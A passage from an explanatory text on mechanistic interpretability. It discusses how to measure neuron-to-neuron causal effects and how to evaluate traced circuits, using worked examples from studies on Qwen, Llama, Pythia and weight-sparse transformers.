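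Dividing the change by the target's standard deviation removes this problem. Over the five reference inputs used earlier, B's values are 0, 2, 2, 2 and 3.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. But the ratio can be large for a target that hardly varies. If a target's standard deviation is 0.01, a drop from 2 to 1.95 counts as five standard deviations, even if no later neuron responds to the drop. The result also depends on the reference inputs. A target that outputs 5 on one token in 10,000 and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so a drop from 5 to 0 on that token counts as 100 standard deviations.

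A source can supply a large share of a target's input and still have no effect on the target's output. In context 2, A supplies half of E's input, but E stays at its cap without A. Shares also become extreme when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If one source contributes 5 and another −4.9, the total is 0.1 and the first source's share is 5,000 percent.

When Arora and colleagues traced the state-capital circuit, they kept a neuron if its attribution score was at least 0.5 percent of the sum of the model's scores for the five most likely next tokens. This cut-off depends partly on an arbitrary quantity, because adding a positive constant to every token's score would raise the sum without changing the model's probabilities. Neurons near the cut-off could then drop out.

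An on/off test is easy to interpret for a ReLU neuron, but it means that a fall from 0.01 to 0 counts as a consequence and a fall from 2 to 0.01 doesn't. For smooth activation functions, the researcher has to choose where "on" begins. If A falls to 1, B falls to 0.5, so B is still active with a cut-off of zero but inactive with Knittel and Pfister's cut-off, which requires an activation above 0.5.

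Whether a neuron flips the model's answer depends on how close the model was to answering differently. A neuron that lowers the margin by 3 won't flip an answer with a margin of 4, while one that lowers it by 0.2 will flip an answer with a margin of 0.1. Counting flips would then rank the weaker neuron above the stronger one.

### How many neurons it takes to flip an answer

Yavuz examined this problem in a second study, which followed a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B had answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 selected neurons made it answer "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was then 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed instead. To find out how much of such a group is necessary, Yavuz tested groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets,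 including the empty one, which is few enough to test them all.

Each question required two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and used the 10 or 11 that each model could answer by a sufficient margin. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, half for their measured effect and half for their estimated effect, then patched in the activations these neurons had at the last token of the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and measured the margin between "Scar" and "Simba".

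| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer flips with all 12 neurons patched | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest flipping subset, Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, range over questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

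Patching twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer. The selected groups were also fairly specific to their own questions. Patching them lowered the margin by more than 150 percent on those questions, but typically by 9 to 18 percent on others.

On the Lion King question, the effect grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons. The answer changed abruptly only because the margin crossed zero. Across questions, a subset's effect averaged about 80 percent of the sum of its neurons' separate effects, and few pairs of neurons had a detectable interaction.

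Since a few neurons often suffice, it is usually wrong to say that the answer changed because of all 12. It is often also wrong to name one particular subset, because another with no neurons in common would have had the same effect. However, Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets by their effect on the margin and didn't check them by letting the model write its answer. Yavuz did check four subsets of four neurons this way in Qwen3-1.7B, on the Lion King question. All four produced "Simba", but they all included the same two neurons.

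Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Among the 28 flipped questions in all three models, they existed for 13 of the 15 with a normal margin below 4 and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz treats this as exploratory because the cutoff of 4 came from looking at the results for Qwen3-1.7B. But we would expect some such pattern from arithmetic alone. If each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, any two can flip an answer with a margin of 1.5, so there can be six non-overlapping pairs. A margin of 6.5 requires seven neurons, and two groups of seven can't be drawn from 12 without overlapping.

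A change in the margin can also have more than one cause. Patching typically raised the model's score for the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", by 4.1 and lowered its score for the correct answer by 3.7. Zeroing a separately selected group mostly lowered the correct answer's score. When Yavuz patched the neurons with their values from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still typically shrank by 85 to 92 percent of its normal size. These neurons are therefore unlike the twelve nearly constant ones in Qwen3-0.6B, but part of their effect is a general disruption that doesn't require information about Simba.

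### Influence and specificity

Philosophers have the same difficulty with ordinary causes. Lewis points out in *Causation as Influence* that a distant planet's gravity slightly changes the path of a rock thrown at a bottle, and so how the bottle breaks. If every difference counts, almost everything that happened beforehand is a cause. Lewis replies that we can usually ignore negligible differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust.

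But a fixed minimum size doesn't always work. If Billy threw an almost identical rock a moment after Suzy, the bottle would have broken in almost the same way without her throw. Her throw then makes only a tiny difference too, but it may still be much larger than the difference Billy's makes. Lewis concludes that we talk about causes as if they were all-or-nothing when they really differ greatly in degree. This is a good reason to compare a source neuron's effect with the effects of other sources on the same target, as well as with a fixed minimum.

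Lewis also argues that there is no definite answer to how much an event can change before it becomes a different event. The same ambiguity affects claims about a neuron's output. If A's activation falls from 2 to 1, B is still active but no longer outputs 2. So B's outputting 2 is a consequence of A's being at 2 rather than 1, but B's being active is not.

Lewis defines influence over a range of changes to avoid relying on a single comparison. One event influences another if a substantial range of fairly small changes to the first would lead to differences in the second. A response curve applies this test to a neuron. By this standard, A influences D even though setting A to zero leaves D unchanged.

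But a neuron can influence a target without having helped to produce the target's actual output. The backup neuron V outputs 0 in the normal run, and the target F computes ReLU(a + v). Setting V to 1 would raise F from 2 to 3, so V can influence F even though it contributes nothing to F on this input.

Some causes also allow finer control than others. A dimmer has a more specific influence on a lamp than an on-off switch. The philosopher James Woodward uses this idea of specificity in a theory of causal explanation, and *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) proposes measuring it with information theory. For a response curve, a researcher can calculate the mutual information between the source values they set and the resulting target values. This is how much knowing the source's value reduces uncertainty about the target's, in bits.

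If A takes each of the five values from 0 to 2 in the response table equally often, the mutual information is 1.92 bits for B, 1.52 for D, 1.37 for C in context 2 and 0 for E in context 2. The maximum for five equally likely values is 2.32 bits. The mutual information depends on which values A takes and how often. If A were only 0 or 0.5, B would always be silent and the specificity would be zero. Griffiths and colleagues show that this dependence is unavoidable, because specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

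### The strength of a connection

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, define the strength of a single connection by what happens when someone cuts it. In place of the source's actual value, the target receives a value drawn at random from the source's usual distribution. The strength is

average over inputs of log₂ [ P(t | all of t's inputs) / P_cut(t | t's other inputs) ]

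where P is the probability of the target's value in the intact system and P_cut is its probability after the cut. Their illustration is a vaccine that works less well for older people, who also ask for it more often. Cutting the connection between wanting the vaccine and becoming infected means giving out the same number of doses at random. In a neural network, a researcher can shuffle the source's activations across inputs and send the shuffled values only to the target. This is resampling applied to a direct effect.

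The measure detects effects that average to zero. Suppose a target neuron is on when exactly one of two other neurons is on, and each of those two is independently on half the time. Turning the first neuron on activates the target if the second is off and silences it if the second is on. The average effect is zero, but the strength of the connection is 1 bit.

Janzing and colleagues also distinguish actual from potential influence. Actual influence depends on how often the source takes each value, while potential influence is the maximum over all possible distributions of those values. They prefer actual influence because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from limited data. Potential influence may be more informative for a neuron that is inactive on almost all text but determines the output on a few tokens.

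The main drawback for neural networks is that bits don't measure the size of an effect. If B's output shrank to a thousandth of its size, A's influence on B would have the same number of bits, provided one could still tell B's values apart. In a network without noise, the measured strength can even be infinite, because with exact real numbers one may be able to recover the source's value from the target's to unlimited precision. The researcher then has to round the activations or add noise, and so must again decide how small a difference to count.

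### Grading a claim

Researchers can also grade a claim about the network instead of a single connection. Geiger and colleagues compare a simplified account with the network over a range of interventions. The researcher chooses how to measure the similarity between the two sets of results, how often to use each intervention, and how to combine the similarities into one score. The account counts as an approximate description of the network if the score passes a chosen cut-off. One such score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patching experiments in which the account and the network give the same output.

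The choice of summary matters. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two numbers after rounding each down to a multiple of ten. Compared with the true sum, rounded down in the same way, its result is off by 10 for 45 percent of the combinations of last digits and correct for the rest. This could equally well be reported as an average error of 4.5, a maximum error of 10 or an accuracy of 55 percent. Geiger and colleagues say that the right measure depends on the purpose, and that safety may require perfect accuracy on some inputs.

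A claim's accuracy also depends on which values the interventions give A. The claim "B is active exactly when A's activation is at least 1" is correct for all five values in the response table but wrong between 2/3 and 1, so its accuracy falls to 83 percent if A's values are spread evenly from 0 to 2.

### Effects that are distinguishable from zero

On a single input, an intervention involves no sampling, but rounding can still produce a small difference when there is no real effect. Computers store activations with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Many language models use bfloat16, which represents numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. A measured difference is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than this rounding error.

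Yavuz estimated the second study's noise floor by re-measuring 30 subsets per question with a different batch size (the number of runs a processor handles together) and without reusing stored results. The largest discrepancy in token scores was between 0.125 and 0.5, depending on the model. Two neurons counted as interacting only if the interaction exceeded both three times this floor and 5 percent of the whole group's effect, so the study may have missed weaker interactions. Rounding also produced exact ties between answers. When Yavuz stopped counting ties as flips, the number of Qwen3-1.7B questions with non-overlapping subsets fell from four to three.

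A simple check is to write the neuron's own activation back in and confirm that the output stays the same. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), which weakens part of a model's weights by a chosen factor, includes a similar check with a factor of 1.

An effect above the noise floor may still be no larger than what random neurons from the same layers would produce. Yavuz used only one random group per question as a baseline, which doesn't show how much such groups vary. With 100 random groups, a researcher could estimate how often a random group has an effect as large as the one observed. The baseline can also be a whole curve. Gong and colleagues gradually removed the primary heads in GPT-2 Small and found that the size of the backup heads' outputs rose by 15 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for matched random heads.

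An average over many inputs also has sampling error. The bootstrap can estimate this error by repeatedly resampling the original data with replacement and recalculating the result. On the 11 questions for Llama-3.2-1B, patching all 12 neurons typically lowered the margin by 189 percent of its normal size, with a 95 percent interval from 135 to 371 percent. The effect was almost certainly large, but the interval is too wide to give more than a rough estimate of its size.

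In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, a Llama model solved 57.8 percent of a set of school maths problems at full strength (interval 55.1 to 60.4). It solved 53.9 percent (51.2 to 56.6) when the chosen part of its weights was weakened to 75 percent, and 46.8 percent (44.0 to 49.6) when that part was weakened to half. The drop at half strength is clear. The intervals for full strength and 75 percent overlap slightly, but this doesn't show that the smaller drop is due to chance. An interval for the difference would be more informative.

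### Effects that are large enough to matter

A narrow confidence interval that excludes zero shows that an effect exists, but the effect may still be too small to matter. Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, studies how to tell whether an effect matters. A researcher first sets a relevance threshold, the smallest effect that would matter. An effect is meaningful if its confidence interval lies entirely above the threshold or entirely below its negative, and negligible if the whole interval lies between those two values. Otherwise the result is unresolved.

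How easily the data can settle the matter depends on

λ = relevance threshold / standard error

which measures the threshold in units of statistical error. Suppose a source's effect on a target has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and average effects below 0.1 don't matter.

| Prompts | λ | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Verdict on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
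| 100 | 1 | 0.03 | −0.17 to 0.23 | Not shown | Unresolved |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Yes | Negligible |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.17 | Yes | Meaningful |

With 100 prompts, the interval is too wide to fit between −0.1 and 0.1, so no result could show that the effect is negligible. Showing that it is negligible would take at least 385 prompts. Hait also proves that as λ approaches zero, no statistical method can separate negligible from meaningful effects better than a rule that ignores the data.

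In the second row, the effect is both different from zero and negligible. Such results become common when a researcher tests many connections on a lot of text. Hait gives an example in which the true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the relevance threshold is 0.2, so 49.5 percent of the effects are negligible. Among the statistically significant effects, the negligible share falls to about 15 percent at a sample size of 37, then rises back towards 49.5 percent with more data, because almost every effect eventually becomes significant.

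A stricter significance level doesn't solve this problem. It requires stronger evidence that an effect isn't zero, but enough data will provide that evidence for an effect of any size. An effect that is negligible on average may still be large on a few inputs.

### Small effects that matter together

A threshold applied to each connection separately can discard many that are important as a group. Suppose 150 neurons each account for 0.4 percent of a model's output score. A threshold of 0.5 percent removes all of them, although together they account for 60 percent of the score.

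Janzing and colleagues note that a set of connections can have nonzero strength even if each connection in it has zero strength. For example, suppose three neurons always agree, each is on half the time, and a target neuron copies the majority. Cutting one connection changes nothing because the other two neurons still agree. Cutting all three makes the target random, which gives the set a strength of 1 bit.

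The individual effects may also add up to far more than the joint effect. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* edits nine neighbouring layers of a Llama model one at a time, and each edit lowers accuracy by 4.9 to 21.2 points. These drops add up to 99.5 points, but editing all nine layers together lowers accuracy by only 34.3. The sum of individual effects is therefore not a reliable estimate of the joint effect. Before discarding connections as too weak, a researcher should replace all of them at once and compare the joint effect with the threshold.

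### A fixed cut-off or the whole curve

The main argument for fixing a cut-off in advance is that it keeps researchers from choosing whichever definition makes their result look best. In the pilot for the study of capital-city questions, Yavuz had decided to count a subset as effective if it lowered the margin by at least half. None of the 4,096 subsets did, since even the full group typically lowered it by only 27 percent. Before collecting more data, Yavuz switched to thresholds relative to the full group's effect. With a threshold of half that effect, each question had between 15 and 306 minimal effective subsets. Yavuz also reported the original result, so readers can judge the change.

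A cut-off is also practical. Even a small language model has hundreds of millions of neuron pairs, too many for anyone to inspect a curve for each. Anyone who prunes a network also has to decide which connections to keep.

But a cut-off discards information. At a threshold of 0.5, effects of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite verdicts, while effects of 0.51 and 5 get the same one. The right threshold also depends on the purpose, so a verdict that suits one reader may be useless to another. Reporting the whole curve lets readers apply their own thresholds. For a claim about one pair of neurons, this seems clearly better than reporting only a verdict, since the curve takes only a few extra runs.

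Researchers who report a curve can still be selective in choosing the range of source values, the context and the measure on the vertical axis, and may emphasise only the most striking point. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* addresses part of this problem by fixing the intervention strengths (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0) before the evaluation and reporting the results as a dose-response curve. Researchers can do the same for neurons by choosing the source values and a relevance threshold beforehand, then plotting the whole curve with the threshold, the noise floor and the random-neuron baseline marked.

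## Testing a traced set of connections

To explain a whole behaviour, such as choosing the right verb form, researchers combine many individual connections into a circuit, a small set of neurons and connections that they think produces the behaviour. They test the circuit by disabling everything outside it and, separately, by disabling the circuit itself. A circuit can pass both tests even if some of its connections do nothing and some important ones are missing.

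### From single effects to a circuit

Arora and colleagues build a circuit in four steps:

1. Choose a measure of the behaviour, such as the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.
2. Estimate every neuron's effect on that measure, with RelP or integrated gradients, and keep the neurons with the highest scores.
3. Estimate the effect of each remaining neuron on each later one, and keep the strongest connections.
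4. Drop any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections.

Pruning methods instead start with all the connections in a model and delete some of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses one called ACDC, which replaces what one component sends to another with the value it would send on a different input. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. It then tests the next connection with the earlier deletions still in place.

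Which connections the method keeps can therefore depend on the order in which it tests them. In context 2 of the example network, either A or U is enough to keep target E at 2. Suppose the replacement value is zero. If the method tests A's connection to E first, E stays at 2, so the method deletes that connection and must then keep U's. If it tests U's connection first, it keeps only A's.

### Faithfulness and completeness

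The two standard scores compare four average values of the chosen measure:

- m(M), in the intact model
- m(∅), after the researcher ablates every candidate neuron
- m(C), after the researcher ablates only the candidates outside the circuit
- m(rest), after the researcher ablates only the circuit.

Arora and colleagues use mean ablation and take their formulas from earlier work that includes *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024):

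faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour without the other neurons, and a completeness of 0, because the other neurons can't reproduce any of it. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score is better. This measure is also unrelated to the completeness of conductance scores, which means that those scores add up to the target's total change.

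The table applies both formulas to the example network, with A and U as the candidates and zero as the replacement value.

| Target | Circuit | m(M) | m(∅) | m(C) | m(rest) | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, context 1 | A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| E, context 2 | A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E, context 2 | A and U | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, context 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

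Faithfulness alone can't detect redundancy. In context 2, A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit for E, and only the completeness score shows that U could have the same effect on E.

A completeness of 0 does not show that a circuit is complete either. C needs both A and U, so a circuit containing only A scores 0 even though it lacks U. *Query Circuits* (2025) makes the same point about language models, where low scores for both a circuit and its complement show only that neither can reproduce the behaviour alone.

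Both scores can be perfect when a circuit omits strong connections. Suppose a model's score on one input is the sum of contributions from three neurons, 4, 3 and −3, and each neuron's contribution averages zero across inputs. A circuit that contains only the first neuron has a faithfulness of 4/4 = 1 and a completeness of (3 − 3)/4 = 0. But removing the second neuron from the intact model would lower the score from 4 to 1. Neither faithfulness nor completeness reflects this because the test never removes the second neuron without the third.

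*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter standard, which requires the circuit and the model to give similar outputs under any knockout. The three-neuron example fails this standard if researchers also knock out neurons outside the circuit. Testing every combination of knockouts is impractical in a language model, so researchers can only test a sample.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

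Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on incomplete sentences such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" and not "is". In harder versions, another noun comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each of four sentence types, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

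With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, though the model has almost 460,000 feedforward neurons at each token position.

They compared these circuits with ones made of features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope are easier to interpret than neurons. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than the feature circuits to reach the same scores, but using RelP removed this difference. This is a good reason to try neurons first, because an autoencoder takes extra training and never reproduces the activations perfectly.

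The result doesn't show that the 200 neurons perform subject-verb agreement on their own. Only feedforward neurons were candidates for the circuit, so the attention heads kept working in every run and could carry information about the subject to the verb's position. Mean ablation also leaves constant contributions in place, so neurons like Yavuz's twelve could be left out of the circuit without lowering its scores.

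Arora and colleagues also tested three ways of ranking the connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which form about 500,000 pairs. RelP estimates of direct effects worked better than RelP estimates of total effects or a version of integrated gradients. This seems reasonable, since a total effect includes influence that passes through other connections in the circuit.

Faithfulness was above 80 percent with about 100,000 connections. Arora and colleagues describe this as 10 percent of the candidates, but they limit the candidates to 500,000, which would make it at least 20 percent, so one of these figures must be wrong. Either way, the circuit has about 100 connections for every neuron they started with, so a circuit with few neurons can still need many connections.

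The test also seems to have removed neurons, not individual connections. Arora and colleagues define ablation as replacing a neuron's activation, and they drop a neuron when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections. A discarded connection between two neurons that remain in the circuit would still operate. If so, the result shows that the ranking of connections helps to choose neurons, but not that the model could do without the discarded connections.

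### From Dallas to Austin

The same method produced the circuit for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 of the circuit's neurons into the six groups shown in the table, using descriptions that another language model wrote.

| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
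| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The groups match those that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model using learned features. The match is less striking than Arora and colleagues say, because they chose the 23 neurons from 257 based on the neurons' descriptions. The labels are also approximate. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds mainly to words ending in "un".

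Scaling the groups gives stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the descriptions. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. We would expect this if the group passed information to later layers about which state the question concerned.

Of the six groups, only "state" could be scaled without changing the top answer. Perhaps other neurons also signal that the question is about a state. Scaling the group by several factors and measuring the margin between "Austin" and the next most likely word each time could show whether the group has a small effect or none.

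These experiments test whether each group affects the answer, but they don't test the connections between groups. To check that the "Texas" neurons act through the "say Austin" neurons, one would have to scale the first group's activations and record the second group's. Path patching could then measure how much of the first group's effect on the answer passes through the second.

### Models trained with few connections

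In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron has a nonzero weight to every entry of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI to have few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the share of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

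The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an optimiser searched for the smallest circuit that still typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent. It removed units from the circuit by fixing them at their average activation over the training text. These units included neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a block reads or writes one entry of the stream.

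Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same general prediction error. The circuit for closing strings has only 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron in the first feedforward block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model must predict the closing mark. Ablating the small circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

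Another circuit led to a prediction about inputs outside the original task. The model closes a list with one bracket or two depending on a signal for open brackets, averaged over the whole text so far. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. This happened in both the pruned model and the complete one, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because nobody had selected the circuit to make this prediction succeed.

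Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer nonzero ones makes a model's predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

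To study dense models, they also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned a translation between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

### Circuits that pruning can create

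Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a fairly weak test of faithfulness. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, requires that a model still work when researchers replace an irrelevant unit's activation with any value the unit takes on the training text. The team's circuits don't fully pass this test, but the team argues that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look much better than they are, because pushing a network into unusual states should harm performance far more often than it helps.

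That argument is convincing for a randomly chosen ablation but less so for a pruning algorithm, which tries many combinations and keeps the ones that work. A replication from February 2026 confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, this time on three tasks in simple English, but found four signs that the circuits produced by pruning can misrepresent the original model.

In the ordinary task, the model had to continue a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". The replication made the task nonsense by changing the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which the model had no reason to produce. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that gave the right answer more than 95 percent of the time. This circuit was larger than the one for the ordinary task, which needed about 10 units, but still tiny.

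In the complete model, one attention head attends from the end of the phrase back to the name. The pruned circuit lacks the units that determine where this head attends, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works only because its remaining units respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

Some units had different roles after pruning. One was active for male names in the complete model but for female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

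**Different behaviour on new inputs.** In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. The pruning examples always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target accuracy. Many of these produced circuits that used only this second rule and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent on such sentences, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

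The last result is the most serious, because a circuit predicted behaviour that the model doesn't have. But the replication used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the original study. Mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, though with about 100 units for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The criticism also applies to the pruning, not the sparse training, and it doesn't undermine the bracket prediction, which Gao and colleagues confirmed in a complete model.

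Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing most units makes the residual stream smaller, so the last normalisation step amplifies whatever remains. A few units that contribute only slightly to the right answer in the complete model can then determine the output. When the replication fixed the normalisation divisors at their normal values, the circuits had to be much larger. These circuits generalised better to sentences with two names of the same gender in a larger model, but worse in a smaller one.

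One response to the replication was that researchers should stop ablating everything outside the circuit at once. Complete ablation lets an optimiser exclude units from the circuit when their effects happen to cancel, like the contributions of 3 and −3 in the earlier example. If researchers instead ablate random subsets, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible, the circuit has to work whether or not the other units are present. This would reveal the cancellation in the example, since ablating only one of the two neurons changes the score by 3.

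### Different settings, different circuits

Reasonable researchers can end up with different circuits for the same behaviour, even without a nonsense task or an adversarial test. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They ran ACDC separately on rare words, common words, two groups in between, and a mixture. Three runs for each condition and model gave 75 circuits, made up of attention heads and whole feedforward blocks.

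The circuits for different word groups differed, but in the largest model most of the difference had nothing to do with how common the words were. Two circuits for different groups shared on average 37 percent of the connections that appeared in either, close to the 39 percent shared by two runs on the same group.

Each circuit also worked almost as well on the other groups' words as on its own. Makou and colleagues added the connections found for only one word group to a core that all the circuits shared. In the four larger models, these connections improved accuracy on the other groups 93 to 97 percent as much as on their own. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave a similar result.

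To check that their method could detect a real difference, researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, separate ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components. The circuits for the two rules shared few connections, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

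A circuit's measured accuracy can also depend on which connections the test keeps. Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected connection. In the largest model, the shared core's accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under the second, more permissive test. If Arora and colleagues removed only whole neurons in their connection test, their test was also of this permissive kind.

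Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the researcher's choices to find out whether two competent analysts would file compatible descriptions of the same AI system under the European Union's AI Act. Mahale traced the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, including the search method, the ablation, the measure of success and the prompts. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that met the size rule. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections.

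Mahale then used a fixed rule to describe each circuit in a short statement giving its size and the layers containing most of it. The statements differed for 73.2 percent of pairs. The most common statement, at 41 percent, described a large circuit in the early layers, and the second most common, at 28 percent, described a small circuit in the late layers.

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored what the statements said about size, the statements still disagreed about the layers in 27.1 percent of pairs, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits of the same sizes. The search therefore finds something real about the model, but its results depend heavily on settings that a report might mention only in passing.

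The two studies seem to disagree about whether different circuits do the same thing. Makou and colleagues found that their circuits were mostly interchangeable. Mahale measured whether two circuits answered the same prompts correctly and got a score of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not versions of one mechanism.

The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and average accuracy was as low as 51 percent at some sizes. We shouldn't expect circuits that barely perform the task to succeed on the same prompts. The accurate circuits also had low agreement beyond chance, but this shows only that their few errors fell on different prompts, not that they reached the right answers in different ways. Makou and colleagues compared circuits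 that mostly worked and came from a single method, which makes their result more convincing but also narrower.

Neither study used individual neurons as units. Yavuz found non-overlapping groups of neurons that could each flip a model's answer, which suggests that neuron circuits have the same problem.

### What a circuit shows about one connection

A high faithfulness score for a circuit is weak evidence about any particular connection in it. If a circuit has 100,000 connections and a faithfulness of 80 percent, deleting any one of them probably wouldn't visibly change the score. Testing a connection requires measuring the source neuron's direct effect on the target neuron. This test should use the complete network, because pruning can change what both neurons respond to.

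A connection that appears in only one circuit may also have been found by chance. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, 90 percent of the connections found for only one word group appeared in just one of three runs, while 57 percent of those found for every group appeared in all three. They recommend running the search at least three times and keeping only the connections found in most runs. Mahale suggests listing all the defensible settings in advance and reporting the share that support a claim. For a claim about one connection, this would be the share of circuits that include it.

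However, a low share doesn't show that a connection is unimportant. If ACDC tested the connections to E in random order in context 2, A's connection would appear in about half of the circuits and U's in the other half, only because the two are redundant.
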